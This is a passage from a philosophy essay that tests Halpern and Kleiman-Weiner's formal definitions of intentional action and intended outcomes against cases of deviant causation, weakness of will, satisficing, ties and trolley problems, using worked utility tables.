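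If A = 1 means "hits the bull's-eye", the action test gives the same result for both shots, because both men hit it and preferred hitting to missing. A modeller can avoid this by letting A = 1 mean "presses the trigger" and treating the hit as an outcome. But this doesn't help with the climber, whose hand movement is itself the accident.

Skill is an uncertain guide to intention when the act is immoral. Malle, in *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, discusses Knobe's claim that people ignore skill in such cases. In one version, which Tadeg Quillien describes in a later paper, the unskilled marksman aims at his aunt and kills her with a lucky shot. Participants judged that he killed her intentionally. Their judgement may partly express blame, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately from intention, so the rifle contest is probably a better test of a definition like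 theirs.

The later paper, Quillien's *Luck and intentional action*, also reports an experiment that varied an agent's luck without changing what she believed or wanted. A girl wants a green gumball and presses the button for a container that holds mostly green ones. Sometimes the machine works normally. Sometimes it malfunctions and draws from the mostly purple container, but a green gumball comes out anyway. The 142 participants in the final sample rated from 1 to 7 whether she got a green gumball intentionally. The average was 4.65 when the machine worked and 3.14 when it malfunctioned. Ratings were also higher when she knew what the buttons did (4.88) than when she pressed one at random (2.91).

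These ratings concern a result, getting a green gumball, and the raters could all still agree that the girl pressed the button on purpose. But the ratings show that people consider how an outcome came about as well as what the agent believed and wanted.

### Adding a variable for the decision

One repair is to represent the agent's decision separately from the movement. For the climber, let D be 1 if he decides to let go and 0 if he does not. Let N be 1 if his nerves open his hand, and A be 1 if his hand opens for either reason:

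A = 1 if D = 1 or N = 1, and 0 otherwise.

We then apply the action test to D instead of A. Letting go counts as intended if the climber intended the decision and the decision at least partly caused his hand to open. Davidson's climber never decided to let go, so D is 0 and the performance condition fails for D = 1. The modeller doesn't have to settle whether the climber could still have held on.

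The same reasoning applies to the nephew who recognises his uncle, the man who trips over the cable, the basketball player and the climber whose attention wanders, because none of them made the relevant decision. It also removes the conflict between the climber and Frankfurt's Jones. Jones decided to use the poison and the climber did not decide to let go, so we can now count the options that each man believes he has.

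The phrase "part of the cause" matters if the climber decides to let go just as his nerves give way. D and N are then both 1, and his hand would still open if D were set to 0. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of causation, the two events together are the cause and each is part of it. He therefore still intended to let go, which seems right.

The repair fails if the decision makes the climber nervous. Suppose he decides to let go in ten seconds, after shouting a warning, and is so appalled at his decision that his hand opens at once. The decision caused the movement, so the repaired test counts the movement as intended. The modeller can exclude this case by holding N at 0 and checking whether the decision would still have opened his hand at that moment. It would not, since he meant to wait. But this check requires the modeller to have already classified nerves as the wrong kind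 of route, so it relies on the modeller's judgment about what Davidson's phrase "in the right way" covers.

The repair also makes the definition less ambitious. Deciding to let go is very close to forming an intention to let go, so the repaired test needs a fact about the agent's mind beyond his probabilities and utilities.

### Changing the payoffs

The other repair is to check whether the agent would have acted differently if he had wanted something different. This follows from Quillien and German's rough definition of the everyday concept, under which someone did X intentionally to the extent that X causally depended on how much he wanted it to happen. We change the payoffs so that another act becomes better and see whether the agent would have switched to it.

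In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's models, the utility function does not appear in any equation, so changing it cannot change the act. To represent how a change in payoffs would change the act, the modeller has to add a variable for the payoffs and specify how the act depends on it.

The man who trips over the cable fails the check, because he would have hit the lever whatever he wanted. For the nephew, the result depends on when we change the payoffs. If he had never wanted to kill his uncle, he would not have been agitated and would not have crashed, so the collision did depend on what he wanted. But if he had stopped wanting it in the last second before the collision, the car would still have hit his uncle. The check gives the right answer only if we make the change after he has become agitated.

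The climber example shows that which payoff we change also matters. We can compare the nervous climber with a calm one who lets go on purpose. We assume that the thought of letting go unnerves the nervous climber only if holding on looks very dangerous.

| Letting go | Holding on | Calm climber | Nervous climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −100 | lets go | hand opens |
| −120 | −100 | holds on | hand opens |
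| −40 | −30 | holds on | holds on |

If we make letting go worse, as in the second row, the calm man holds on but the nervous man still drops his companion, because the thought of letting go upsets him as much as before, if not more. If we instead make holding on safer, as in the third row, the nervous man is no longer tempted, so his nerves stay steady and he holds on too. A modeller who tried only this second change would wrongly conclude that the nervous man had let go intentionally. A deliberate act should change whenever the comparison of expected utilities is reversed, so the modeller needs to try several ways of reversing it.

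Frankfurt's case of Jones is a counterexample even to this more careful version. Jones poisons Smith on his own, and Black does nothing. But Black would have made Jones poison Smith if necessary, so changing Jones's payoffs never changes the movement. Using the decision variable handles this case better.

Quillien and German use another case to show the opposite error. A king's advisers put a sensor on his head, learn that he would favour building a bridge, and have it built without asking him. The bridge depends on what the king wants, because the advisers would not have built it if he had wanted something else. But he made no decision, so he did not build it intentionally. Quillien and German therefore add that the agent's attitude must lead to the result in the usual way, through the expected utilities the agent calculates and the choice the agent makes. Their full account combines the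 two repairs.

In Quillien and German's experiments, people who read about deviant causal chains were almost as reluctant to say that the agent's desire caused the outcome as to say that he acted intentionally. The two judgements differed in a case designed to separate them, as the account predicts. This supports the combination as a description of how people use the word "intentionally". It does not settle which routes from a desire to an act really are the right ones, because Quillien and German aimed to describe the everyday concept, so they need only say which routes people regard as normal.

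The payoff check has a practical advantage over the decision variable because one can sometimes carry it out by changing an agent's incentives and watching what it does. This makes it useful for machines. Nobody can rerun the climber's fall with different payoffs, so a court would have to rely on what he said and how his hand moved.

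## Deliberate acts that are not the best option

The comparison condition can also fail when nothing accidental has happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the utilities for such a case, although they use them to discuss intended outcomes. An agent can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. Each person saved adds 10 to her utility. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin her new shoes, which reduces her utility by 10.5, and any rescue reduces it by 1 for time and trouble.

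| Act | People saved | Shoes | Overhead | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| save Tom and Jim | 20 | −10.5 | −1 | 8.5 |
| save George | 10 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original example she saves George. Suppose instead that all three are drowning in a river. She looks at them, knows what she would give up for each rescue, and wades in for Tom and Jim. She performed the act and had three feasible actions, but 8.5 is less than 9, so the comparison condition fails. By the action test, she did not intend to save Tom and Jim.

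This looks wrong. She walked to the two men and pulled them out one after the other, and if Tom had slipped from her grip, she would have caught him again. If asked, she could have said at once what she was doing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain an intended act as one that was not accidental, and hers was not. They also describe saving Tom and Jim as the "moral" action, so their definition implies that the agent who does the right thing did not intend to do it. She may also get no credit for it. Their degree of praiseworthiness is 0 for any outcome the agent did not intend, and if saving George is among the acts used for comparison, their definition for outcomes implies that she did not intend the two men's survival.

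The woman could have exactly the utilities in the table and still save Tom and Jim. She might think it better to save George but give in to the other two men's shouts, add up the numbers wrongly, or settle for the first rescue that seems good enough. Often, though, a choice like hers does show that the assigned utilities are wrong. They were wrong for the bystander at the trolley lever, who could not bring himself to kill, and a woman who gives up her shoes for two lives may care more about lives than the table allows.

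### Acting against one's own judgement

Philosophers speak of weakness of will, or *akrasia*, when someone freely does one thing while judging that another would be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the definition from Donald Davidson's 1970 paper on the subject. An agent who does b acts incontinently, as Davidson puts it, if and only if

- he does b intentionally,
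- he believes that an alternative action a is open to him, and
- he judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do a than b.

Davidson thought nobody could prove that such acts exist, but that it was "absolutely certain" that they do. The action test rules them out if the agent's utilities match his judgements about what is better. The action he judges better, a, then has a higher expected utility than the one he performs, b, so b fails the comparison condition and was not intended. This agrees with Socrates, who claims in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Davidson's climber but not this consequence of their definition.

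Michael Bratman's example of Sam shows why this consequence is hard to accept. Sam is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early tomorrow with a clear head. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining seem stronger than his reasons for drinking. Sam agrees: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." If abstaining is worth 10 to him and drinking is worth 3, drinking is the worse option, so the test implies that he did not intend to drink, even though he knows what is in the glass and keeps refilling it.

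Some acts against an agent's judgement are unintended. In an example of Davidson's, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, a man thinks it best not to send a valentine to Margery Morningstar, but sends one to Margery Eveningstar without knowing that she is the same woman. He did not intentionally send a valentine to Margery Morningstar, and if the modeller describes the act as sending one to Morningstar, the comparison condition correctly fails. But it also fails for Sam, who has made no such mistake.

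The philosopher R. M. Hare agreed with Socrates and explained apparent weakness of will in two ways. Some people cannot resist, like Medea, whom he described as powerless against her emotions. Others don't really hold the judgement they profess, and when they say "I ought to stop" they mean only that most people would say so. Under either explanation, the action test would give the right result. If Sam can't stop drinking, the choice condition fails and the act is unintended. If he doesn't really think abstaining is better, drinking the wine has the higher expected utility for him and the act is intended.

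Such people exist, but J. L. Austin described someone who fits neither explanation. At a college dinner, an ice-cream pudding is cut into one segment per person, and he takes two. He does not snatch or lose control of himself. Austin says that we often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". The man could have taken one, and he may sincerely believe that he should have.

A person who acts against their own judgement can also be doing the better thing. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but does not. If a modeller bases Huck's utilities on that belief, then under the definition Huck did not intend to protect Jim. A utility function that includes his affection for Jim would give a better result, but it would no longer match what Huck thinks he ought to do.

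Davidson tried to make room for weakness of will while keeping two principles that seem to exclude it. According to the first, if an agent wants to do *a* more than *b* and believes he is free to do either, he will do *a* intentionally if he does either intentionally. It follows that he wants whatever he does intentionally at least as much as the alternatives. This is very close to the comparison condition if utility is the strength of his wants. According to the second principle, if he judges *a* to be better than *b*, he wants to do *a* more.

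Davidson's solution was that a judgement "all things considered" is conditional. It concerns what is better given the reasons the agent has reviewed, and he can make it without concluding that the act is better outright. Similarly, a detective can see that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. Sergio Tenenbaum adds, in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, that on Davidson's view the weak-willed agent accepts an unconditional judgement in favour of what he does. If util represented that unconditional judgement, Sam's drinking would meet the comparison condition. But many philosophers reject this view of the weak-willed agent, and Sam seems to have concluded unconditionally that he would do better to abstain.

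### Errors of arithmetic

Suppose now that the woman at the river has no weakness to overcome, but miscalculates 20 − 10.5 − 1 as 9.5. She saves Tom and Jim because 9.5 is more than 9. The correct total is still 8.5, so by the test she did not intend to save them.

An error of fact has the opposite effect. Suppose she adds correctly but wrongly believes that there is a one-in-ten chance that her shoes will survive. The expected utility of saving Tom and Jim is then

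20 − 0.9 × 10.5 − 1 = 9.55,

which is more than 9, so she intended to save them. In both versions she thinks that saving the two men is slightly better for her, and in both she is wrong. The verdicts differ because an epistemic state includes her mistaken beliefs about shoes but has no place for a slip in her addition.

A modeller could reply that util represents what the agent wants, so if she values the first rescue at 9.5, its utility is 9.5. That reply handles this mistake, but it doesn't help if she values every world correctly and then makes a mistake when averaging those values by probability, because the comparison condition uses the correct average.

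The action test also assumes that an agent who knows the equations knows everything that follows from them. In chess, the rules determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost, so the test would treat a player who knows the rules as knowing this for every position. But Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, might allow about 10²⁴ legal variations.

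Suppose a chess player who knows the rules has a move that begins a forced win, but the winning line is too long for her to find. After half an hour's thought she plays a different move, which allows her opponent to draw. Let a win be worth 1 and a draw 0. The winning line would have guaranteed her 1. If she thinks her opponent might find the draw, the move she played has a lower expected utility, so by the test she did not intend to play it. A modeller can avoid this result by treating her false belief about where the move leads like Ruth's false belief about the jar of arsenic, but the settings in K would then contain equations that contradict the rules of chess.

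### Stopping at a good enough option

Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such calculations at all when a choice is even slightly complex, so he did not think miscalculation was the main difficulty. He suggested that people often simplify by dividing outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the agent's *aspiration level* as the boundary. If the alternatives come up one at a time, the agent takes the first satisfactory one. Economists now call this *satisficing*.

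In one of Simon's examples, someone selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. The seller would prefer $25,000, but may have to accept or reject each offer before the next arrives.

Suppose a seller receives an offer of $16,000. If someone asked her, she would give even chances to an offer of $20,000 or $14,000 tomorrow, and she would accept either. Waiting is therefore worth

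0.5 × $20,000 + 0.5 × $14,000 = $17,000

on average. But she has never done this sum. The offer is above her limit, so she signs. If her utility is the price in dollars, accepting falls short by $1,000, and by the test she did not intend to accept the offer.

The usual defence is to include the trouble of looking further in the comparison. If she would give up more than $1,000 to avoid another day of showing strangers round the house, she was right to accept, and the comparison condition holds. Simon considered this idea and wrote that if people could measure the cost of finding alternatives in the same units as the payoffs, one could calculate how persistent they ought to be. His central argument was that people generally don't know these costs.

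He also worked out that an ideal seller would set her lowest acceptable price on a given day equal to the price she could expect if the house stayed unsold that day and she set all her later limits in the best way. To calculate this, she would need almost complete information about the probability of every later offer. An ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations".

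A satisficer may also stop before considering a better option. Simon distinguished the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set that she considers. Suppose the woman at the river sees Tom and Jim, finds that rescue good enough, and never thinks about George. If R(A) contains only the acts she considered, the comparison is between 8.5 and 0, so she counts as intending to save them. Restricting R(A) in this way also gives the right verdict on the bank clerk who hands over the money at gunpoint without thinking of the steel shutter. But it doesn't correct the verdict on the house seller if she knew she could wait, or on a rescuer who knows that saving George would suit her a little better and doesn't bother to change direction.

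### Where the utilities come from

In these examples the utilities were fixed before the agent acted. A modeller who estimates utilities from evidence other than the act will find people who deliberately choose an option that is not the best by their own utilities. Under the comparison condition, those acts are unintended. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is another example.

The alternative is to infer the utilities from the act. If the woman saved Tom and Jim, that must have been worth at least 9 to her, and if Sam drank, he must have preferred the wine. Economists who use *revealed preference* infer wants from choices in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare held that people's actions infallibly reveal their evaluations. If utilities are inferred this way, every voluntary act passes the comparison condition, so the condition adds nothing to the performance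 and choice conditions.

Even accidents might pass the test. If a modeller infers utilities from everything an agent's body does, someone who slips and falls into a river counts as having preferred to fall in. The modeller could avoid this by inferring utilities only from voluntary acts, but he would then have to know already which acts were voluntary, which the test was supposed to help him find out.

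One response to the charge of emptiness is to fit a single utility function to all of the agent's choices instead of just one. An individual act can then depart from that function, so the comparison condition can exclude some acts and is no longer empty. However, if Sam abstains on most nights, the function that best fits his choices will favour abstaining, and his drinking tonight will again count as unintended.

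A better reply in Sam's case is to use his utilities at the moment he acts. In the afternoon he cares more about a clear head, but late in the evening, with the bottle in front of him, he may want the wine more, even though he still thinks he should leave it alone. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that the motivational force of a want can be out of line with the agent's evaluation of what he wants. Rewards that seem close, for example, can influence an agent far out of proportion to the value he places on them when he reflects. If util measures this force, drinking has the highest utility and Sam intended to drink. How much Sam would pay for the next glass, for example, can be independent evidence of this force, so the comparison condition is not trivial.

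This reply keeps the first of Davidson's principles, about what people want and do, but gives up the link between judging an act better and wanting it more. Critics of accounts like Mele's ask in what sense an agent acts freely if a force she does not endorse drives her, and a modeller would have to answer that before listing her feasible actions. Using utilities at the moment of action also counts some accidents as intended. If Sam puts the glass to his lips, decides against drinking, and swallows the wine only because someone jogs his arm, swallowing may still have been what he most wanted at that moment. The reply doesn't apply to errors of arithmetic or to satisficing, because in those cases the agent's wants may not have changed by the moment of action.

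Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could also defend the action test by appealing to their assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, which they use to work out what she would have done if the act had made no difference to some outcome. An agent who always maximises expected utility never deliberately does anything that is second best for her. If she ends up saving Tom and Jim, with a utility of 8.5, something must have interfered with her control. The comparison condition is then a reliable way to detect such accidents, and it isn't empty, because the utilities need not be derived from the act.

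The assumption does not help with accidents that happen to be best for the agent, such as when the man trips and falls against the trolley lever. It also limits the definition to agents who satisfy it, so the test would not apply to Sam, instead of giving the wrong result. That is a fair defence of the formal definition, but the restriction excludes much of human conduct, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their definition to human climbers, drivers and poisoners.

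### Two identical cans

The comparison condition uses a weak inequality (≥). If the woman's shoes were worth 10 instead of 10.5, both rescues would have a utility of 9, and she would have intended whichever one she carried out. With a strict inequality (>), she would have intended neither. A strict version would also have to leave the act itself out of the comparison. The condition compares the act with every action in R(A), including itself, and that difference is always 0, so nobody would ever intend anything if ≥ were simply replaced with >.

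Ties are common. In *Picking and Choosing*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discuss a shopper in front of a row of Campbell's soup cans. In their terms, people *choose* when they take an alternative because they prefer it, and *pick* when they are indifferent. Cass Sunstein adds in *Picking vs. Choosing* that picking is easier and simpler, which gives it big advantages in everyday life. As with the identical tins earlier, the weak inequality rightly counts the shopper's pick as intended.

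The test also counts some accidents as intended. Suppose she reaches for the left-hand can, but somebody bumps her elbow and her hand closes on the right-hand one. The two cans are equally good, so the test implies that she intended to take the right-hand one. A strict inequality would exclude this accident, but it would also exclude her deliberate pick.

According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent whose reasons do not single out one option has to fall back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Her preferences do not settle which of the cans she gets, whether she picks it or somebody bumps her elbow. No comparison of utilities can distinguish these two cases, because they differ in whether she controls her hand, which her utilities do not represent.

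The protection for ties also disappears when another option is only a little better. If the left-hand can is slightly closer and this is worth 0.001 to her, the definition implies that she no longer intends to take the right-hand one, even if she reaches for it without interference.

### Repairing the comparison

The woman who deliberately saves Tom and Jim can be compared with a second woman on the same bank, who runs towards George but slips in the mud and slides into the water beside Tom and Jim. They grab her coat and pull themselves out, and her shoes are ruined too. If the action variable records only whom she saved, the two women performed the same act, with the same options, beliefs and utilities. Under the original test, neither woman intended the rescue, which is correct only for the woman who slipped. A revised test that changes only the comparison must give the same result for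 both women, so if it counts the deliberate rescue as intended, it also counts the accidental one as intended.

The table shows which acts on the river bank would pass under several rules. These acts pass whether or not the agent meant to perform them.

| Rule for the comparison | Saves Tom and Jim (8.5) | Saves George (9) | Does nothing (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least as good as every alternative | fails | passes | fails |
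| within 0.5 of the best | passes | passes | fails |
| at least as good as doing nothing | passes | passes | passes |
| at least 8 | passes | passes | fails |
| best worst case | fails | passes | fails |

The simplest change is to add a tolerance margin. An act would count as intended if its expected utility fell short of the best by no more than some fixed amount, here 0.5. This would also cover choosing the soup can that is slightly further away. But it would count every slip that does the agent little harm as intended, and most everyday slips are of this kind. Someone who presses the wrong lift button by accident loses only half a minute, so a margin of 0.5 would make that press intended. To cover Sam's act, the margin would have to be at least 7, and more serious accidents would then count as intended too.

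A fixed margin also depends on the scale of the utilities. Expressing it as a share of the distance between the best and worst options avoids this, but makes the margin depend on options the agent would never consider. On the river bank, the share is 0.5 out of 9, or about 5.6%. Suppose the woman could also hold all three people under water, an act with a utility of −200. The distance is then 209, and 5.6% of it is about 11.6. Freezing has a utility of 0, which is 9 below the best option and so within the margin, and a woman who freezes would count as having intended to do nothing.

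A rule that compares the act only with a default, such as doing nothing, easily counts both rescues as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a similar restriction for intended outcomes, because people often compare what they are doing with doing nothing. For intended acts, though, the rule is very permissive, because any accident passes if it leaves the agent better off than doing nothing would have. Doing nothing always passes, because the rule compares it with itself, so a woman who stands paralysed with shock while three people drown would count as having intended to do nothing. The rule still gives the wrong answer about Sam if abstaining is his default.

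A modeller could use the agent's aspiration level instead. If the woman is content with anything worth at least 8, both rescues meet that level and doing nothing does not. The same rule also classifies the house seller's case correctly. But it counts any accident with a satisfactory result as intended, including the slide into the river. The level must also change with the circumstances, because an agent at a trolley lever may have only bad options. Simon allowed for this by supposing that the level falls when satisfactory alternatives are hard to find.

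Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest other decision rules, such as maximin, which compares only the worst result of each act. Maximin changes nothing with the original rescue numbers, because each act has only one possible result.

Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the woman will reach George too late. Trying to save him has an expected utility of

0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × (−1) = 8.8,

which is still more than 8.5. But its worst result is −1, while saving Tom and Jim is certain to give her 8.5. Under maximin she therefore intended to save Tom and Jim if she did so, and the woman who slid into the river passes as well. Anyone who deliberately goes after George now fails, although he has a 98% chance of success. Maximin can only help if it is the rule that the agent herself follows.

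They also suggest using a set of probability measures instead of a single one. Suppose the woman knows only that her probability p of failing to save George is between 0 and 0.1. The expected utility of trying to save him is 9 − 10p, which lies between 8 and 9. A cautious rule compares the lowest expected utilities, 8.5 for Tom and Jim and 8 for George, so only the rescue of Tom and Jim passes. A more permissive rule accepts an act if it is best under at least one probability measure in the set. Saving George is best if p is below 0.05, and saving Tom and Jim is best if p is above 0.05, so both rescues pass. This rule suits an agent who could reasonably have chosen either rescue, but it also counts either one as intended when she does it by mistake.

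Fitting the decision rule to the agent can give the right verdict on a satisficer, a cautious rescuer or a one-boxer. It doesn't help with Sam, because people can deliberately break a rule they accept. It also doesn't help with a rescuer who miscalculates when applying her own rule.

The payoff check that follows from Quillien and German's definition does better because it tests whether the act depends on the payoffs, rather than whether it is best. Suppose the woman who is content with 8 had been wearing shoes worth 12. Saving Tom and Jim would then have been worth only 7, so she would have gone on to George, whereas the woman who slipped would have slid into the river anyway. Sam would put the glass down if the wine had turned to vinegar. If the rescuer who calculated 9.5 had made the same mistake with the more expensive shoes, she would have calculated 8 and saved George. The woman content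 with 8, Sam and this rescuer could then all count as acting intentionally without having found the best option. But the modeller would have to know how they would respond to different payoffs, which their beliefs and utilities alone do not determine.

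## Intending an act and intending its outcomes

The woman who wades in for Tom and Jim does so to keep them alive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use their second definition, the *outcome test*, to decide whether she intended that result. In her case it can disagree with the action test, even though both tests use the same epistemic state and compare expected utilities.

### Guaranteeing an outcome in advance

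Under the outcome test, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his act made no difference to it. To check this, the modeller fixes the outcome variable at the value the act would give it and recalculates the expected utilities of the alternatives. If at least one alternative is now as good as the act or better, the agent intended the outcome.

Take the agent at the trolley lever who cares only about deaths and effort and thinks the lever works with probability 0.8. Pulling has an expected utility of −1.9 and standing by has −5. We now fix O₁, the fate of the five, as pulling would leave it: they live in the settings where the lever works and die in the settings where it is jammed. Standing by is then worth

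0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1,

which is better than −1.9, so he intends to affect whether the five live. If we instead fix O₂, the fate of the man on the side track, standing by is worth 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × (−5) = −5.8. He would still pull, so the man's death gives him no reason to.

Standing by is also the better option, at −1.8, when both variables are fixed. But fixing O₁ alone was enough to make it better, so the definition needs a rule that excludes unnecessary variables. Without that rule, any side effect could count as intended if the modeller fixed it along with the outcome the agent wanted.

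The test also works for the man who stands by because he cannot bring himself to kill. Standing by is worth −5 to him and pulling −9.9. If the man on the side track were certain to survive, pulling would be worth

0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (−5.1) = −1.1,

and he would pull. Fixing the deaths of the five instead makes pulling even worse. He therefore stands by to spare the one man, and he does not intend the five to die.

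### Definition 4.4 and the philanthropist

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example of an agent with several reasons to act. A philanthropist called Daniel can fund one of two programmes or do nothing. The first supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and the second supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and running a programme costs 1, so the first is worth 8, the second 6 and doing nothing 0. He chooses the first. If the 5 schools were guaranteed anyway, doing nothing would be worth 5, and if the 4 clinics were guaranteed it would be worth 4. Both are still less than the 8 he gets from the first programme, so checking one variable at a time against doing nothing would imply that he intended to help neither the schools nor the clinics.

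The definition therefore allows a variable to belong to a larger set that together accounts for the choice. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of act a. Write EU(a′; X) for the expected utility of a′ when an intervention fixes every variable in the set X at the value that a would give it in each causal setting. The *reference set*, REF(a), contains the feasible alternatives with which the modeller compares a, and never a itself. Under Definition 4.4, an agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if some set O′ that includes all of O meets two conditions:

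- *Sufficiency*: EU(a) ≤ EU(a′; O′) for at least one a′ in REF(a).
- *Minimality*: for every smaller set O* that we get by leaving something out of O′, EU(a) > EU(a′; O*) for every a′ in REF(a).

The table gives the values of Daniel's two alternatives when some of the results of the first programme are guaranteed. An alternative has to reach 8 to be as good as the first programme.

| Guaranteed in advance | Second programme | Doing nothing |
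|---|---|---|
| neither | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| both | 8 | 9 |

If REF(a) contains only doing nothing, guaranteeing either the schools or the clinics alone would not make Daniel switch, but guaranteeing both would, so he intends to affect both. If REF(a) also contains the second programme, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make him switch. The set containing both variables is then no longer minimal, so he intends to affect only the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard this as the wrong answer, and it is their main reason for not always comparing an act with every alternative.

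They suggest filling the reference set with acts that are appropriate from some point of view, such as the default, the expected act or the morally best one. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is an equally well-paid job that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way.

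Comparing an act with a moral alternative can also reveal a less flattering purpose. If we compare saving George only with doing nothing, the agent at the river intends to affect whether George lives but not whether her new shoes survive. If we add saving Tom and Jim to the reference set, she also intends to protect her shoes, because if they were guaranteed to survive, saving Tom and Jim would have a utility of 19, compared with 9 for saving George.

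### Which value the agent intends

A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore need a further definition to pick out the intended value. Under Definition 4.8, an agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if

- she intends to affect O by doing a,
- she gives some positive probability to a setting in which doing a leads to O = o, and
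- for every other value o* that she thinks a might lead to,

Σ Pr(M, u) × util(w(M, O ← o, u)) ≥ Σ Pr(M, u) × util(w(M, O ← o*, u)).

In words, o has to be the best of the values she thinks might result. The agent at the trolley lever therefore intends the five to live, even if the lever is jammed and they die.

The rule about the best value sounds odd when success is unlikely. By this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize of $5,000,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that "hopes" would be a better word, and that one can hope for any reasonably good result, not only the best.

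### When the two tests agree

The minimality condition has a consequence that connects the outcome test to the action test. The empty set is one of the smaller sets O*, and fixing no variables leaves every alternative at its original value. So if an agent intends to affect anything by doing a, then

EU(a) > EU(a′) for every a′ in REF(a).

If the reference set contains all the other feasible actions, the act must be strictly better than every alternative. An agent who performs it therefore meets all three conditions of the action test. So with a full reference set, an agent cannot intend an outcome by an act without intending the act.

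An agent can intend an act under these definitions without intending any of its outcomes. Suppose a can of soup is worth 5 to a shopper and taking one costs her 1 in effort, so each of two identical cans is worth 4 and leaving without soup is worth 0. She takes the left one. By the action test she intends to take it, since ties count. But taking it is not strictly better than taking the right one, so if the reference set includes every alternative, she intends no outcome, not even having soup. Removing the right-hand can from the reference set solves this. If she were certain to have soup anyway, leaving without taking a can would be worth 5, more than the 4 from taking the left one, so she intends to affect whether she has soup.

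The version of Definition 4.4 in the conference proceedings handles this shopper better. It requires that fixing the outcomes make an alternative strictly better than the act, but it allows the act to be only as good as its alternatives beforehand. The strict requirement causes a problem when pulling the trolley lever takes no effort and the side track is empty. Guaranteeing the lives of the five people then makes standing by exactly as good as pulling, so under the conference version, the agent who pulls does not intend to save them.

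An act done for its own sake can also be intended without any intended outcome. Suppose a man hums because he likes humming, and nothing else depends on it. The action test correctly counts the humming as intended. Guaranteeing an outcome would not make silence as good as humming, so he intends no outcome, which also seems right. If the modeller adds a variable for his enjoyment and makes his utility depend on that rather than on the humming itself, he hums in order to enjoy himself.

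### Intending Tom's survival by an unintended act

A smaller reference set can make a result intended under the outcome test even though the act is unintended under the action test. The woman at the river saves Tom and Jim, an act worth 8.5 to her, although saving George was worth 9. Suppose the reference set for the outcome test contains only doing nothing. Doing nothing would be worth 10 if Tom were certain to survive, which is more than 8.5. It is worth 0 with nothing guaranteed, so the set containing only Tom's survival is minimal. She therefore intends Tom to live, and by the same reasoning she intends Jim to live. But she did not intend to save them under the action test, because it compares her act with saving George.

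Both tests would give the same answer if they used the same alternatives. There are two ways to do this. The first is to compare the act with every alternative in both tests. The woman then intends neither the rescue nor the two men's survival, which is consistent but implausible. Daniel also no longer intends to help the clinics.

The second is to replace R(A) with REF(a) in the comparison condition, so that an act only has to be at least as good as the alternatives in its reference set. The inequality that follows from minimality then guarantees that a performed act with an intended outcome also meets this condition. If we compare the rescue only with doing nothing, the woman intended both the rescue and its results.

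With that reference set, however, the accidental slide into the river counts as intended, as it did under the rule that compares an act only with a default. The modeller must also choose a different reference set when the agent does nothing, because an act cannot belong to its own reference set.

Another problem is that whether the act counts as intended now depends on which alternatives the modeller chose. That is reasonable for outcomes, since whether someone took a job for the money may well depend on which other jobs we have in mind. But whether the woman waded in or slipped doesn't depend on what we compare it with. If one modeller compares her act with doing nothing and another also includes saving George, they will disagree about whether she acted on purpose, even if they agree about everything she believed, wanted and could do.

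### Means and ends

The outcome test also depends on how the modeller divides events into variables. In the *loop* version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five people, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man on the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use separate variables for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping. If the trolley were certain to hit the man whatever the agent did, it would stop anyway, and the agent would have no reason to pull the lever. If only the man's death were certain, the trolley might still reach the five, so the agent would still have a reason to pull it. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model instead uses a single variable for the hit and the death, the agent intends the death.

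Their example of a student is more awkward. Studying itself has a utility of -1 for her, and it leads to good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each, so studying is worth 19 in total and not studying is worth 0. If good grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too, and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying better than studying, so the definition implies that she intends to get good grades but not to get a job.

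Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and assigning the value of the grades to that feeling. The feeling and the job then form a minimal set, so she intends the job too, although her aims are the same in both models. The action test is less sensitive to this change, because studying is still worth 19 and not studying is still worth 0.

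### Trolley judgements and influence diagrams

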